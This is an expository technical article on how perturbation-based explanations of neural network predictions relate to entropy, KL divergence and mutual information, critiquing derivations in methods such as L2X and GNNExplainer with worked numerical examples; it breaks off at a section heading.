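# Information-theoretic interpretations of perturbation-based explanations for neural network predictions

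## What are perturbation-based explanations, and what do entropy and mutual information measure?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list, such as 0.72 for "truck", 0.11 for "trailer", and small numbers for the rest. These probabilities don't show why "truck" ranked highest, and a person can't find the reason by reading the network's millions of parameters. To produce a perturbation-based explanation, a researcher or an algorithm hides or alters parts of the input, records how the output changes, and looks for a small part of the input that is enough to keep the prediction. That part serves as the explanation for that one input.

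Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 methods that simulate removing features, where a feature is one unit of the input, such as a pixel or a patient's age. Some of these methods are justified using information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and messages that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The claim is that the features a method selects carry the most information about the prediction. How far this claim holds depends on what "information" and "prediction" mean, and both words can be defined in several ways.

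### Keeping a part of the input, or deleting it

Here $x$ is the input, $S$ is the set of features that stay visible, and $x_S$ denotes their values in $x$. A mask $m$ is a vector with one number per feature, 1 to keep the feature and 0 to hide it. A soft mask also allows values in between, so an algorithm can adjust it in small steps.

There are two natural things to look for with a mask. Preservation means finding the smallest part that keeps the output when everything else disappears, or "minimal sufficient evidence", as *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) puts it. Deletion means finding the smallest part whose removal changes the output. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, wrote both as games over a mask:

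$$\text{preservation:}\quad \min_m\ \lambda\|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x;m)) \qquad\qquad \text{deletion:}\quad \min_m\ \lambda\|1-m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

Here $\Phi(x;m)$ is the image after masking, $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, and $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's entries. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty per visible pixel in the preservation game and per hidden pixel in the deletion game.

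Fong and Vedaldi mostly played the deletion game, blurring regions of photographs and feeding the results to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For a picture of a truck, the mask covered the upper half of the vehicle. Another explanation method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. For a plate of chocolate sauce, the mask covered the spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar of sauce. They guess that the training photographs for that class contain more spoons than jars. Explanations like these are useful because they are claims about the network that someone can check by editing the picture again.

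The same idea applies to text and graphs. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the sentence "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" a probability of 0.9 for "positive". Preservation might return only the word "superb", if that word alone keeps the probability near 0.9. If a network labels a molecule as toxic from its atoms and bonds, the subset is a group of atoms with the bonds between them, and deletion means cutting bonds until the label changes.

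Preservation and deletion need not pick the same part. If a review praises both "superb acting" and "a wonderful score", either adjective may be enough to keep the verdict positive, whereas deletion has to remove both. Experiments show differences too. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the area of the mask in advance and searches for the best mask of that size. In its worked image example, keeping about 15% of the area gave a higher class score than the whole image did, and deleting about 20% lowered the score about as far as perturbing everything. (So a preserved region can overshoot the original output, which makes "keeps the prediction" a looser condition than it sounds.)

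Deletion also has an awkward objective, because it rewards an output far from the original without specifying a target. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) uses the network's prediction on an all-zero input as the target. Even so, on data from a hidden Markov model, deletion beat preservation on recall (0.863 against 0.781) but did worse on every other measure. Deletion is still used. For example, *On Thin Ice* (2025) applies it to an object detector for conservation monitoring, covering image segments with a constant colour, blur or noise until the detector's confidence falls below a threshold.

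Gradient-based methods, the main alternative, differentiate the class score with respect to each input feature, so they measure the effect of tiny changes rather than removal. Fong and Vedaldi point out that the gradient of a linear classifier $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle+b$ is $w$ for every image, so it cannot explain any particular image. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) also reviews evidence that many heatmaps from modified backward passes stay nearly the same when the class changes.

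### Entropy, and how much of it a subset removes

Information theory applies to random variables, so a classifier's input and output must first be defined as random variables. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) does this by treating the network as a conditional distribution. An input $X$ is drawn from the data, and then a class $Y$ is drawn with the probabilities that the network outputs for that input. Because $Y$ comes from the network's output and is not the true label, an explanation that is informative about $Y$ may be informative about a mistake.

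All the definitions can be illustrated with a toy example in which a network sorts messages into spam and not spam. The only feature is whether the word "prize" occurs, which it does in a quarter of all messages. The class is spam with probability 1/2 when the word occurs and never spam when it does not, so the overall probability of spam is 1/8.

The starting point is the surprise of a single outcome, $-\log_2 p$, in bits. The textbook chapter *Information Theory* uses playing cards: learning that a card is a heart gives 2 bits, and learning that it is the three of spades gives about 5.7. In the toy example "spam" carries 3 bits and "not spam" 0.193. Entropy is the average surprise:

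$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y) = \tfrac18\cdot 3 + \tfrac78\cdot 0.193 = 0.544 \text{ bits}.$$

*A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) derives this average by counting sequences. In a long sequence of $N$ independent outcomes, each class turns up close to its expected number of times. The number of sequences with those counts grows like $2^{N H(Y)}$, so telling them apart takes about $N H(Y)$ bits. The labels of a thousand messages from the toy filter therefore fit into roughly 544 bits instead of 1,000. Entropy is 0 when one class is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 k$ for $k$ classes, when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits (McAllester, 2023, *Some Information Theory*).

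Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once the values of the subset are known:

$$H(Y|X_S) = \sum_{x_S} p(x_S)\, H(Y|X_S=x_S) = \tfrac14\cdot 1 + \tfrac34\cdot 0 = 0.25 \text{ bits}.$$

The word "prize" reduces uncertainty on average across all messages, but a message that contains it leaves a full bit of uncertainty, more than the 0.544 bits there were before anyone opened the message. Capital letters ($X_S$) mark the average over inputs, and small letters ($x_S$) mark the values in one particular input. Results about the average do not automatically carry over to the single input we want to explain.

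Mutual information is the average reduction:

$$I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X_S) = 0.544 - 0.25 = 0.294 \text{ bits}.$$

It also has a form that breaks it up into single events. The pointwise mutual information of one subset value and one class is

$$\mathrm{pmi}(x_S,y) = \log_2\frac{p(y|x_S)}{p(y)}.$$

For "prize" and spam this is $\log_2(0.5/0.125) = 2$ bits, because the word makes spam four times as likely. For "prize" and not spam it is −0.81 bits, because the word makes that class less likely. For the absence of the word and not spam it is 0.19 bits. Weighting these by how often each pair occurs (1/8, 1/8 and 3/4) gives 0.294 bits again. Pointwise values can be negative but mutual information cannot, which is one reason the phrase "the information in a feature" can mislead when used loosely.

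Witten also proves that adding another observed variable never reduces mutual information, by writing the gain as a weighted sum of nonnegative terms. The complete input is therefore always at least as informative as any fixed part of it, so the search for the most informative subset has a trivial answer unless the subset's size is limited.

### KL divergence and cross-entropy

The non-negative terms in Witten's proof are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences. Given a distribution $p$ and a second distribution $q$ that someone uses in its place, the KL divergence is

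$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Let $p=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ be the class probabilities for a message with "prize", and $q=(\tfrac18,\tfrac78)$ the probabilities over all messages. Then $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = 0.596$ bits. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.456 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Witten interprets it by considering a person who believes $q$ when the outcomes actually follow $p$. After $N$ outcomes, that person assigns the observed frequencies a probability that shrinks like $2^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$. Here each additional message with the word cuts that probability by about a third, so it doesn't take many messages to show that the belief is wrong.

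KL divergence is never negative, and the proof is short. The logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \le \log_2\sum_y q(y) \le 0,$$

where the sums run over the classes with $p(y)>0$. Equality holds only when $p=q$. Mutual information is itself an average of KL divergences, from the distribution given the subset to the overall one: $\tfrac14\cdot 0.596 + \tfrac34\cdot 0.193 = 0.294$ bits. That is why it cannot be negative.

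Cross-entropy is the average surprise of a person who predicts with $q$ while outcomes follow $p$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ splits it in two:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|q).$$

With the numbers above, $1.596 = 1 + 0.596$. The entropy $H(p)$ is the surprise that no prediction could avoid, and the KL divergence is the extra surprise from using $q$ instead of $p$. Minimising cross-entropy is therefore the same as minimising KL divergence, provided $p$ stays fixed while $q$ varies. If $p$ also changes during the search, $H(p)$ can change too, and the two minimisations can have different answers.

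When $p$ puts all its probability on one class $c$, its entropy is 0 and the cross-entropy reduces to $-\log_2 q(c)$, the usual training loss for classifiers. In the example in *Information Theory*, a model assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 to the correct classes of two inputs, so the average loss is 0.949 nats, or 1.37 bits.

### Two bits that are useless apart

Ranking features by their individual mutual information with $Y$ and keeping the top few can miss features that are informative only in combination. For example, let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair bits and let $Y$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. Before either bit is observed, $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $H(Y)=1$ bit. This is still true after observing $A$ alone, because $Y$ equals $B$ if $A=0$ and the opposite of $B$ if $A=1$. The same holds for observing $B$ alone. Each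 bit therefore has zero mutual information with $Y$, but the two together determine $Y$ and have 1 bit of mutual information with it.

| Visible features | $H(Y\mid X_S)$ | $I(X_S;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| $A$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| $B$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The one-feature scores add up to 0, but the pair scores 1 bit. Scoring $A$ and $B$ separately can't determine how to divide that bit between them, so the score has to be assigned to the subset. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives a continuous example: four clouds of points on the corners of a square, with classes assigned by exclusive-or. The classes overlap completely along either axis but separate easily in the plane. Chen and colleagues included a similar case in their test data, which has ten random features. Only the first two affect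 the class, through their product, and each is independent of $Y$ on its own.

Scores of single features can also add up to more than the information the features give together. If $B$ is a copy of $A$ and $Y=A$, each bit alone gives 1 bit of information about $Y$, and both together still give only 1.

Preservation and deletion also differ for the exclusive-or, but in the opposite direction from the film review with two words of praise. Preserving the prediction requires keeping both bits, while hiding either one is enough to destroy it.

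### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

Every quantity above is a function of a probability distribution over classes. Papers on perturbation-based explanations use three different distributions, sometimes under the same symbol.

The full prediction, $p(y|x)$, is what the network outputs for the complete input. The subset conditional, $p(y|x_S)$, is the full prediction averaged over all inputs that share the values $x_S$, each weighted by how likely it is given those values:

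$$p(y|x_S) = \sum_{x'} p(x'|x_S)\,p(y|x').$$

The masked prediction is the network's output when a filler (zeros, blur, noise) replaces the hidden features.

Conditional entropy and mutual information are defined using the subset conditional, since $H(Y|X_S=x_S)$ is by definition its entropy. The subset conditional is hard to compute because it averages over every way of completing the input. Chen and colleagues consider it impossible to compute for a generic model, so they train a second network, a surrogate model, to approximate it from inputs with zeros in the hidden places. Fong and Vedaldi's games use the masked prediction, which takes one run of the network. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging with the conditional distribution is the only way to remove features that agrees with the axioms of probability.

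The choice of filler can change the prediction. For example, if a network computes the exclusive-or perfectly and its input is $A=1$, $B=1$, keeping only $A$ and filling in 0 for $B$ changes the output from 0 to 1.

| Distribution | Probability of $Y=0$ | Probability of $Y=1$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Subset conditional | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Masked prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

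Knowing $A$ alone leaves one full bit of uncertainty about $Y$, but the masked prediction has zero entropy and gives the wrong class. A filler of 1 would have produced $Y=0$ with equal certainty. Averaging the two masked predictions equally gives the subset conditional, because $B$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of $A$.

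## How does mutual information become a rule for choosing a subset?

Researchers usually justify the search for a good subset with a derivation of four lines, under the same size limit $|S|\le k$ throughout:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\max_S\ I(X_S;Y)\\
&\max_S\ \big[H(Y)-H(Y|X_S)\big]\\
&\max_S\ \big[-H(Y|X_S)\big]\\
&\min_S\ H(Y|X_S)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line states the aim and limits the subset's size, because otherwise the complete input would automatically be optimal. The second substitutes the definition of mutual information. The third drops $H(Y)$, which depends only on the class frequencies $p(y)=\sum_x p(x)\,p(y|x)$. The data and the network fix these frequencies regardless of $S$, so $H(Y)$ adds the same amount to every subset's score and cannot change which subset scores highest. The last line flips the sign, which gives the simpler task of finding the $k$ features that leave the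 least uncertainty about the network's output.

All four lines are exact if both entropies come from the same random experiment, in which someone draws an input from the data, draws a class from the full prediction, and then reveals the features in $S$. This requires computing $H(Y|X_S)$ from the subset conditional.

The aim in the first line is still current. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) looks for the subgraph $S$ of a graph $G$ that maximises $I(S;Y)$, and it allows two kinds of limit: a cap on the subgraph's size, or a cap on $I(S;G)$, the information that the subgraph carries about the whole graph. (In that paper $Y$ is the graph's true category rather than a fixed network's output.)

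The averaged quantity can also be estimated from data, as *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) does to score methods that highlight the most important words of a text. It computes $H(Y)$ from how often a binary label occurs and estimates the remaining entropy for each sample from its five nearest neighbours in feature space. It then subtracts the average of these estimates from $H(Y)$ and divides the difference by $H(Y)$. The score is the fraction of label uncertainty that the top highlights remove, measured over a whole set of samples and not for a single text.

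### One selector for the whole data distribution

Chen and colleagues let the subset differ from input to input. Their method, L2X (from "Learning to Explain"), uses a selector $\mathcal{E}$ that takes an input and returns $k$ of its features, or a probability for each possible set of $k$ features. Drawing an input at random and applying the selector gives a random $X_S$, and the objective is

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\ I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{subject to } S\sim\mathcal{E}(X).$$

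The selector gets a single score over the whole data distribution, even though it chooses a separate subset for each film review or photograph.

Their Theorem 1 turns this global objective into a rule for one input at a time. The best selector picks

$$\mathcal{E}^*(x)=\arg\min_S\ \sum_y p(y|x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y|x_S)}.$$

The sum is the average message length, in bits, when a sender transmits classes drawn from the full prediction $p(y|x)$ using a code designed from $x_S$ alone. The designer's best guess at the class probabilities is $p(y|x_S)$, and the best code for that guess uses $\log_2 1/p(y|x_S)$ bits for class $y$, so likely classes get short codewords. (Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, but the average approaches this length when long sequences are encoded together.) A subset is good if its code gives messages nearly as short, on average, as a code designed from the complete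 input. Since the sum is a cross-entropy, it equals the entropy of the full prediction, which is the same for all subsets, plus the KL divergence from the full prediction to the subset conditional. By the theorem, the selector should therefore choose the subset that minimizes this divergence.

Take an input for which the network gives 0.9 to the first of two classes and 0.1 to the second, and four candidate subsets of equal size:

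| Subset conditional | Entropy of the subset conditional | Average message length for this input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 0.52 bits |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 5.98 bits |

A code designed from the complete input would need 0.47 bits. A code designed from the subset with 0.8/0.2 would need only 0.05 bits more, so that subset is the best choice under Theorem 1. Choosing the subset with the lowest entropy would instead select the overconfident 0.99/0.01, which has the same entropy as a subset that reverses the prediction to 0.01/0.99.

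This looks like a contradiction, because the four-line derivation ends by minimising an entropy. The two agree once we average over inputs. For a fixed subset, the message length averaged over all inputs that share the values $x_S$ is

$$\sum_{x'}p(x'|x_S)\sum_y p(y|x')\log_2\frac{1}{p(y|x_S)}=\sum_y p(y|x_S)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y|x_S)}=H(Y|X_S=x_S),$$

and a further average over $x_S$ gives $H(Y|X_S)$. Some inputs with those values have longer messages than the entropy and others have shorter ones, so the entropy is right for the group and may be wrong for any member of it.

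The proof first shows that, for each input, no mixture of subsets has a shorter average message length than the best single subset. No selector can therefore have a shorter average over all inputs than $\mathcal{E}^*$. Since mutual information is $H(Y)$ minus this average, $\mathcal{E}^*$ maximizes it. Conversely, a selector that picks a worse subset on a group of inputs with positive probability has a strictly longer average, so it can't be optimal. A weak point of the proof is that it uses the same $p(y|x_S)$ for every selector, even though the choice of features can itself reveal something about the class.

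### One graph at a time

GNNExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks, uses the same derivation without a data distribution. A graph neural network makes a prediction about a node by passing messages along edges, so the prediction depends only on the part of the graph whose messages reach the node, called the node's computation graph, $G_c$. In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) use the example of a hypothetical social network in which the model predicts that a person will take up basketball. The explanation is a small group of friends who enjoy ball games, along with the few personal features that matter.

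They write the objective for a subgraph $G_S$ with node features $X_S$ as

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big)=H(Y)-H(Y|G=G_S,X=X_S),$$

drop $H(Y)$ as constant "because $\Phi$ is fixed for a trained GNN", where $\Phi$ is the network, and minimise

$$H(Y|G=G_S,X=X_S)=-\mathbb{E}_{Y|G_S,X_S}\big[\log P_\Phi(Y|G=G_S,X=X_S)\big]$$

under a size limit $K_M$. On the page this matches the last lines of the standard derivation, but two things have changed. The condition $G=G_S$ refers to one particular subgraph, where $H(Y|X_S)$ averages over all the values that the subset could take. And $P_\Phi$ is the network's output when it runs on the subgraph alone, which is a masked prediction, with deletion of edges in place of a filler.

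Ying and colleagues add that the chosen subgraph in effect maximises the probability of the original prediction, but this doesn't follow from the formula. The expectation is over the network's prediction from the subgraph, so a subgraph that makes the network certain of another class scores as well as one that makes it certain of the original class, as in the last row of the table above. When users want to know why the network predicted a certain class, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with a cross-entropy loss on that class.

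Deng and colleagues give the general version, describing methods that learn an informative subset of an image or graph as maximising $MI(X_s,Y)$ with $|X_s|<M$. They take $H(Y)$ to be constant for the same reason, which reduces the objective to minimising $H(Y|X=X_s)$. The masked input is $X_s=mx+(1-m)\eta$, where $m$ is the mask and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. When they introduce their own back-propagation method in the same paper, they point out that an objective averaged over the whole data distribution highlights globally important features, whereas explaining a single input requires examining the network's behaviour near that input. They don't apply this point to the subset objective, though it holds there too.

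Later methods repeat the step. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) adopts GNNExplainer's objective and describes the mutual information as quantifying the probability of the original prediction when the network sees only the explanatory subgraph. But mutual information is an average reduction in uncertainty, not a probability for one graph. *NAEx* (2025), which explains why a model matches a node in one network with a node in another, drops the entropy H(Y) because it "is fixed for a trained model".

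*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) works out which subgraph minimises the single-graph objective for a one-layer network. Each neighbour of the node adds a fixed positive or negative amount to the score, and the best subgraph keeps exactly the neighbours whose contribution is positive. (In this case, the paper's "conditional entropy" is the average surprise of one class.) This subgraph is a sensible explanation of the score, but it depends only on this graph and the network's weights. If the class frequencies or the rest of the dataset changed while the network stayed the same, the subgraph would not change, whereas a mutual information over the data would.

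### How much does one observed value tell?

Neuroscientists had already faced the problem of getting from an average to a single case. They compute the mutual information between the stimuli they present to an animal and the responses of a neuron, then ask how much one particular response conveys about the stimulus. The definition of mutual information doesn't determine this, because different formulas for a single response can all average to the same mutual information.

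Two formulas measure the information a single value $x_S$ provides about $Y$. Specific surprise is the KL divergence from the overall class frequencies to the subset conditional, $\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x_S)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$. Specific information is the drop in entropy, $H(Y)-H(Y|X_S=x_S)$, which *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) describes as the change in uncertainty on observing one response. Both average to $I(X_S;Y)$ when each value is weighted by how often it occurs. GNNExplainer's difference has the form of specific information, with one subgraph in place of the response.

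Specific information can be negative, because a subset can make the prediction less certain. If two classes occur with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, and observing the subset changes their probabilities to 0.5 each, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the specific information is −0.53 bits. Specific surprise measures how much the prediction changed, so it is positive for the same subset, at 0.74 bits.

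The spam filter that reacts to the word "prize" shows what this does to an explanation:

| Message | Share of messages | Probability of spam | Specific information | Specific surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains "prize" | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.456 bits | 0.596 bits |
| does not contain it | 3/4 | 0 | 0.544 bits | 0.193 bits |
| average | | 1/8 | 0.294 bits | 0.294 bits |

The word "prize" is misinformative and its absence is informative under specific information. Under specific surprise, the word is about three times as informative as its absence. Someone asking why the filter gave a message a higher probability of being spam would want to hear about the word.

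An observation with a negative value can still point toward the truth. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, a study of which stimuli neurons encode best, gives the example of a rare stimulus. Weak evidence for it at first raises the entropy, because belief had been concentrated on the common stimuli, but also raises the probability of the true stimulus relative to the others. Similarly, the word "prize" in a spam message raises both the probability of spam and the uncertainty.

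Specific surprise is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, but DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, argued for specific information instead. They showed that the then-common definition isn't additive, meaning that the information from successive observations doesn't add up to the information from all of them together, and they proved that specific information is the only measure that is additive. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) identifies the older measure as specific surprise and explains the failure with two observations, the second of which undoes the first. Suppose one feature moves the probabilities of two outcomes from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1 and another moves them back. The specific surprises are 0.53 and 0.74 bits, which add up to 1.27, though the pair leaves the probabilities unchanged and has a surprise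 of 0. The specific information is +0.53 and then −0.53 bits, which add up to 0, so an additive measure has to allow negative values.

Bezzi (2006), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, compares four single-case measures and finds that none has all the properties of mutual information. Specific surprise is the only nonnegative one that averages to the mutual information, and specific information is the only fully additive one. Any weighted mixture of the two also averages to the mutual information, so there are infinitely many candidates. His example is a rat on a track divided into positions, with a neuron that fires at a variable rate in one position and is silent everywhere else. If the rate varies enough, specific information ranks that position as the least informative, because the neuron's response there is the hardest to predict. The other three measures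 rank it as the most informative, which matches the usual description of the neuron as coding for that place.

The difference between specific surprise and specific information matters most when classes are unbalanced. If all $k$ classes are equally common, the two are equal, because the KL divergence from the class frequencies is $\log_2 k$ minus the entropy of the subset conditional. In a dataset with a rare class, such as a disease, fraud or spam, minimising entropy for one input favours features that strongly indicate the common class over features that make the rare class more likely but leave the prediction uncertain.

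With $p(y)$ fixed, dropping $H(Y)$ still doesn't change the result for a single input, and the search returns the subset with the greatest specific information. Calling this quantity mutual information is a mistake, because it can be negative.

### When is H(Y) a constant?

The other doubtful step is more serious, because it can change which subset looks best. $H(Y)-H(Y|X_S)$ is a mutual information only if both terms describe the same $Y$. This requires the predictions from subsets to average back to the overall class frequencies:

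$$\sum_{x_S}p(x_S)\,q(y|x_S)=p(y),$$

where $q(y|x_S)$ is whatever distribution the method uses for the subset. The subset conditional meets this condition automatically, since averaging over completions and then over subset values is the same as averaging over all inputs. Nothing makes a masked prediction meet it.

Consider a classifier of photographs with two balanced classes, cats and dogs, so that $H(Y)=1$ bit. Shown a completely blank image, the network answers "cat" with probability 0.99. Now hide everything. The masked prediction is 0.99/0.01 for every photograph, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, and the formula gives

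$$H(Y)-H(Y|\text{blank})=1-0.08=0.92\text{ bits}.$$

The true figure is 0, because a blank image is the same whatever the photograph was and so carries no information about it. The error is in the first term, which should be the entropy of the predictions on blank images. Those predictions are "cat" 99% of the time, so their entropy is 0.08 bits, and $0.08-0.08=0$.

The search also goes wrong because an empty subset satisfies any size limit. A patch containing a dog's face, on which the network answers "dog" with probability 0.95, scores only 0.71 bits. An algorithm that minimises entropy would therefore discard the face and return the blank image, which the network assigns to the wrong class. Filling the removed pixels with noise instead of blanks doesn't help if the network is confident about noise.

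Some graph networks have this kind of default answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews the case of a network that outputs class 0 through a learned bias term, a constant added to the score, and switches to class 1 only when it finds a particular motif (a small pattern of connected nodes). No explainer can recover the motif that defines class 0, because the network never uses it. *DT+GNN* (2022), which builds a graph network from decision trees so that people can read its rules, found the same behavior on a dataset of graphs that contain either a house shape or a cycle. The network learned only what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses". *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that this affected explanation quality across several networks and explainers. On its two-class GRID-HOUSE data, the explanations for class 1 were clearly the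 best. It calls those for the "default" class unreliable, since the reason for a prediction may be the absence of evidence for the alternative.

*DT+GNN* concludes that when a network predicts a class from its bias terms, no part of the input should count as important. If an explanation only has to preserve the prediction, the empty subset is then a reasonable choice, because the network would have answered "cycle" without any input. But the empty subset carries no information about the graph. Under the information-theoretic interpretation, the right explanation for "cycle" may be large, because knowing that a graph contains no house requires looking at all of it.

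The masked prediction can err in the other direction too, by understating the information in a subset. *Explaining the Explainers* also uses graphs in which the class depends on how many star shapes sit on a random background. The explainers found the stars, but the network may also have needed a sizeable part of the background to predict the class. The stars carry all the information about the class, because their number determines it, but the network's prediction can be uncertain when its input is only the stars.

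Treating the subgraph as random, as GNNExplainer does, does not make minimising entropy equivalent to maximising mutual information. Ying and colleagues give each edge a probability and minimise the average entropy over random subgraphs. This is a true conditional entropy, but the corresponding $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the average prediction over those subgraphs, which changes as the search changes the edge probabilities. Suppose one subgraph of a molecule makes the network certain of "toxic" and another makes it certain of "harmless". Picking each half the time gives an average entropy of 0 and an average prediction of 0.5/0.5, hence 1 bit of mutual information. Always picking the first gives $0-0=0$ bits. Maximising mutual information would therefore keep both contradictory subgraphs. Minimising the average entropy does not distinguish between the two options, and a user wants the second,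 which has no mutual information. The same holds for an image mask whose only randomness is the noise in the hidden pixels.

$H(Y)$ therefore has three possible meanings in these derivations:

| What $H(Y)$ is the entropy of | Same for every subset? | Is $H(Y)$ minus the conditional entropy a mutual information? |
|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies over the data | Yes | Only if the subset predictions average back to them |
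| The full prediction on the one input | Yes | No |
| The average of the subset predictions | Not in general | Yes |

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* computes $H(Y)$ from the network's prediction on the full input graph. If that prediction is 0.99/0.01, $H(Y)$ is 0.08 bits, so no subgraph can score above 0.08, and a subgraph that keeps the prediction at 0.9/0.1 scores 0.08 − 0.47 = −0.39. This $H(Y)$ can be dropped because it is the same for every subgraph, but the score was never mutual information, which can't be negative.

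### What a defender can keep

The averaged claim survives intact. For a fixed set of features, minimising the conditional entropy over the data maximises mutual information exactly, provided that the method uses the subset conditional. Theorem 1 then says what the averaged objective asks of a single input: stay close to the full prediction. If a method can't compute the subset conditional and uses some other guess $q$, it can still score the guess against the full prediction, and for a fixed subset

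$$H(Y)-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p(y|x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(y|x_S)}\Big]\ \le\ I(X_S;Y).$$

The gap is an average KL divergence from the subset conditional to $q$, so it can't be negative. Chen and colleagues use this inequality to justify their surrogate model, but it also holds for a masked prediction. For the blank image, the bound is $1-3.33=-2.33$ bits, which is far below the true value of 0 but still valid. An algorithm that scores subsets this way may underrate a good subset because the network handles the filler badly, but it won't give a blank image a positive score.

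For one input, with entropy computed from the masked prediction, the method can be defended as a heuristic that looks for a small part of the input on which the network is still confident. This can work well. On synthetic graphs with planted motifs, Ying and colleagues report explanation accuracy up to 43.0% better than the baselines. That result supports the search procedure, but it doesn't depend on interpreting the procedure in terms of mutual information. It also comes from tasks where a planted motif decides the label, so the subgraph that keeps the network confident is most likely to be the informative one.

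It takes little compute to check whether a given network's masked predictions average to the class frequencies. One run on a fully hidden input shows whether the network has a confident default. Running the method's masks on a few hundred inputs and averaging the predictions then gives a distribution to compare with the class frequencies. A large mismatch means that $H(Y)$ and the conditional entropy belong to different random variables, so their difference isn't an amount of information.

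## What does cross-entropy do when one class is to be explained?

GNNExplainer's entropy objective can favour a subgraph that supports a class other than the predicted one. Ying and colleagues offer a second objective for users who want to know why the network predicts a certain class, or how to make it predict a desired one. It replaces the conditional entropy with the cross-entropy between a class label $y$ and the masked prediction:

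$$\min_M\ -\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathbf{1}[y=c]\,\log P_\Phi\big(Y=c\,|\,G=A\odot\sigma(M)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the table of edges in the computation graph, and $M$ holds one adjustable number per edge. The function $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each edge by the result, so $\sigma(M)$ is a soft mask. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=c]$ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. Only one of the $C$ terms survives, and the objective is

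$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y\,|\,\text{masked graph}\big).$$

Minimising the cross-entropy for one class $y$ maximises the probability that the network assigns to $y$ on the masked graph. Ying and colleagues had claimed that minimising the entropy does the same when $y$ is the predicted class.

The two objectives can also move a search in opposite directions. Suppose there are two classes, and the starting mask weakens the graph so much that the network gives the originally predicted class a probability of only $p=0.45$. The slope of the two-class entropy is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is positive below 0.5, so gradient descent lowers $p$ further and moves toward a subgraph that supports the other class. The slope of $-\log p$ is $-1/p$, which is always negative, so gradient descent raises $p$.

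Deng and colleagues describe this replacement as usual for methods that learn masks, on both images and graphs, when an end user asks why the network predicted a certain label.

### Which class is the target?

The label $y$ can be any class. In a footnote, Ying and colleagues use the network's own predicted class to answer "why this label?" and the true class to answer "how could the network be made to predict the desired label?". If the network classified the input correctly, the two classes are the same. If it didn't, searching with the predicted class finds the edges that support the mistake, and searching with the true class finds edges that would have supported the right answer. A mask can only weaken or remove edges, so the second search can show which edges to keep but not which to add.

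In *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*, part of the PyTorch Geometric library for graph networks, the loss compares the masked prediction with a `target` that the caller must supply. An older, deprecated wrapper in the same file sets the target by running the network on the complete graph and taking the class with the highest score. The only entropy in the file is that of the mask's entries, which is a penalty that pushes them towards 0 or 1 and does not measure uncertainty about the class.

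The Deep Graph Library's documentation of GNNExplainer describes a loss between the masked prediction and "the original model prediction", which could mean either the top class or the full list of probabilities.

### Three scores for one input

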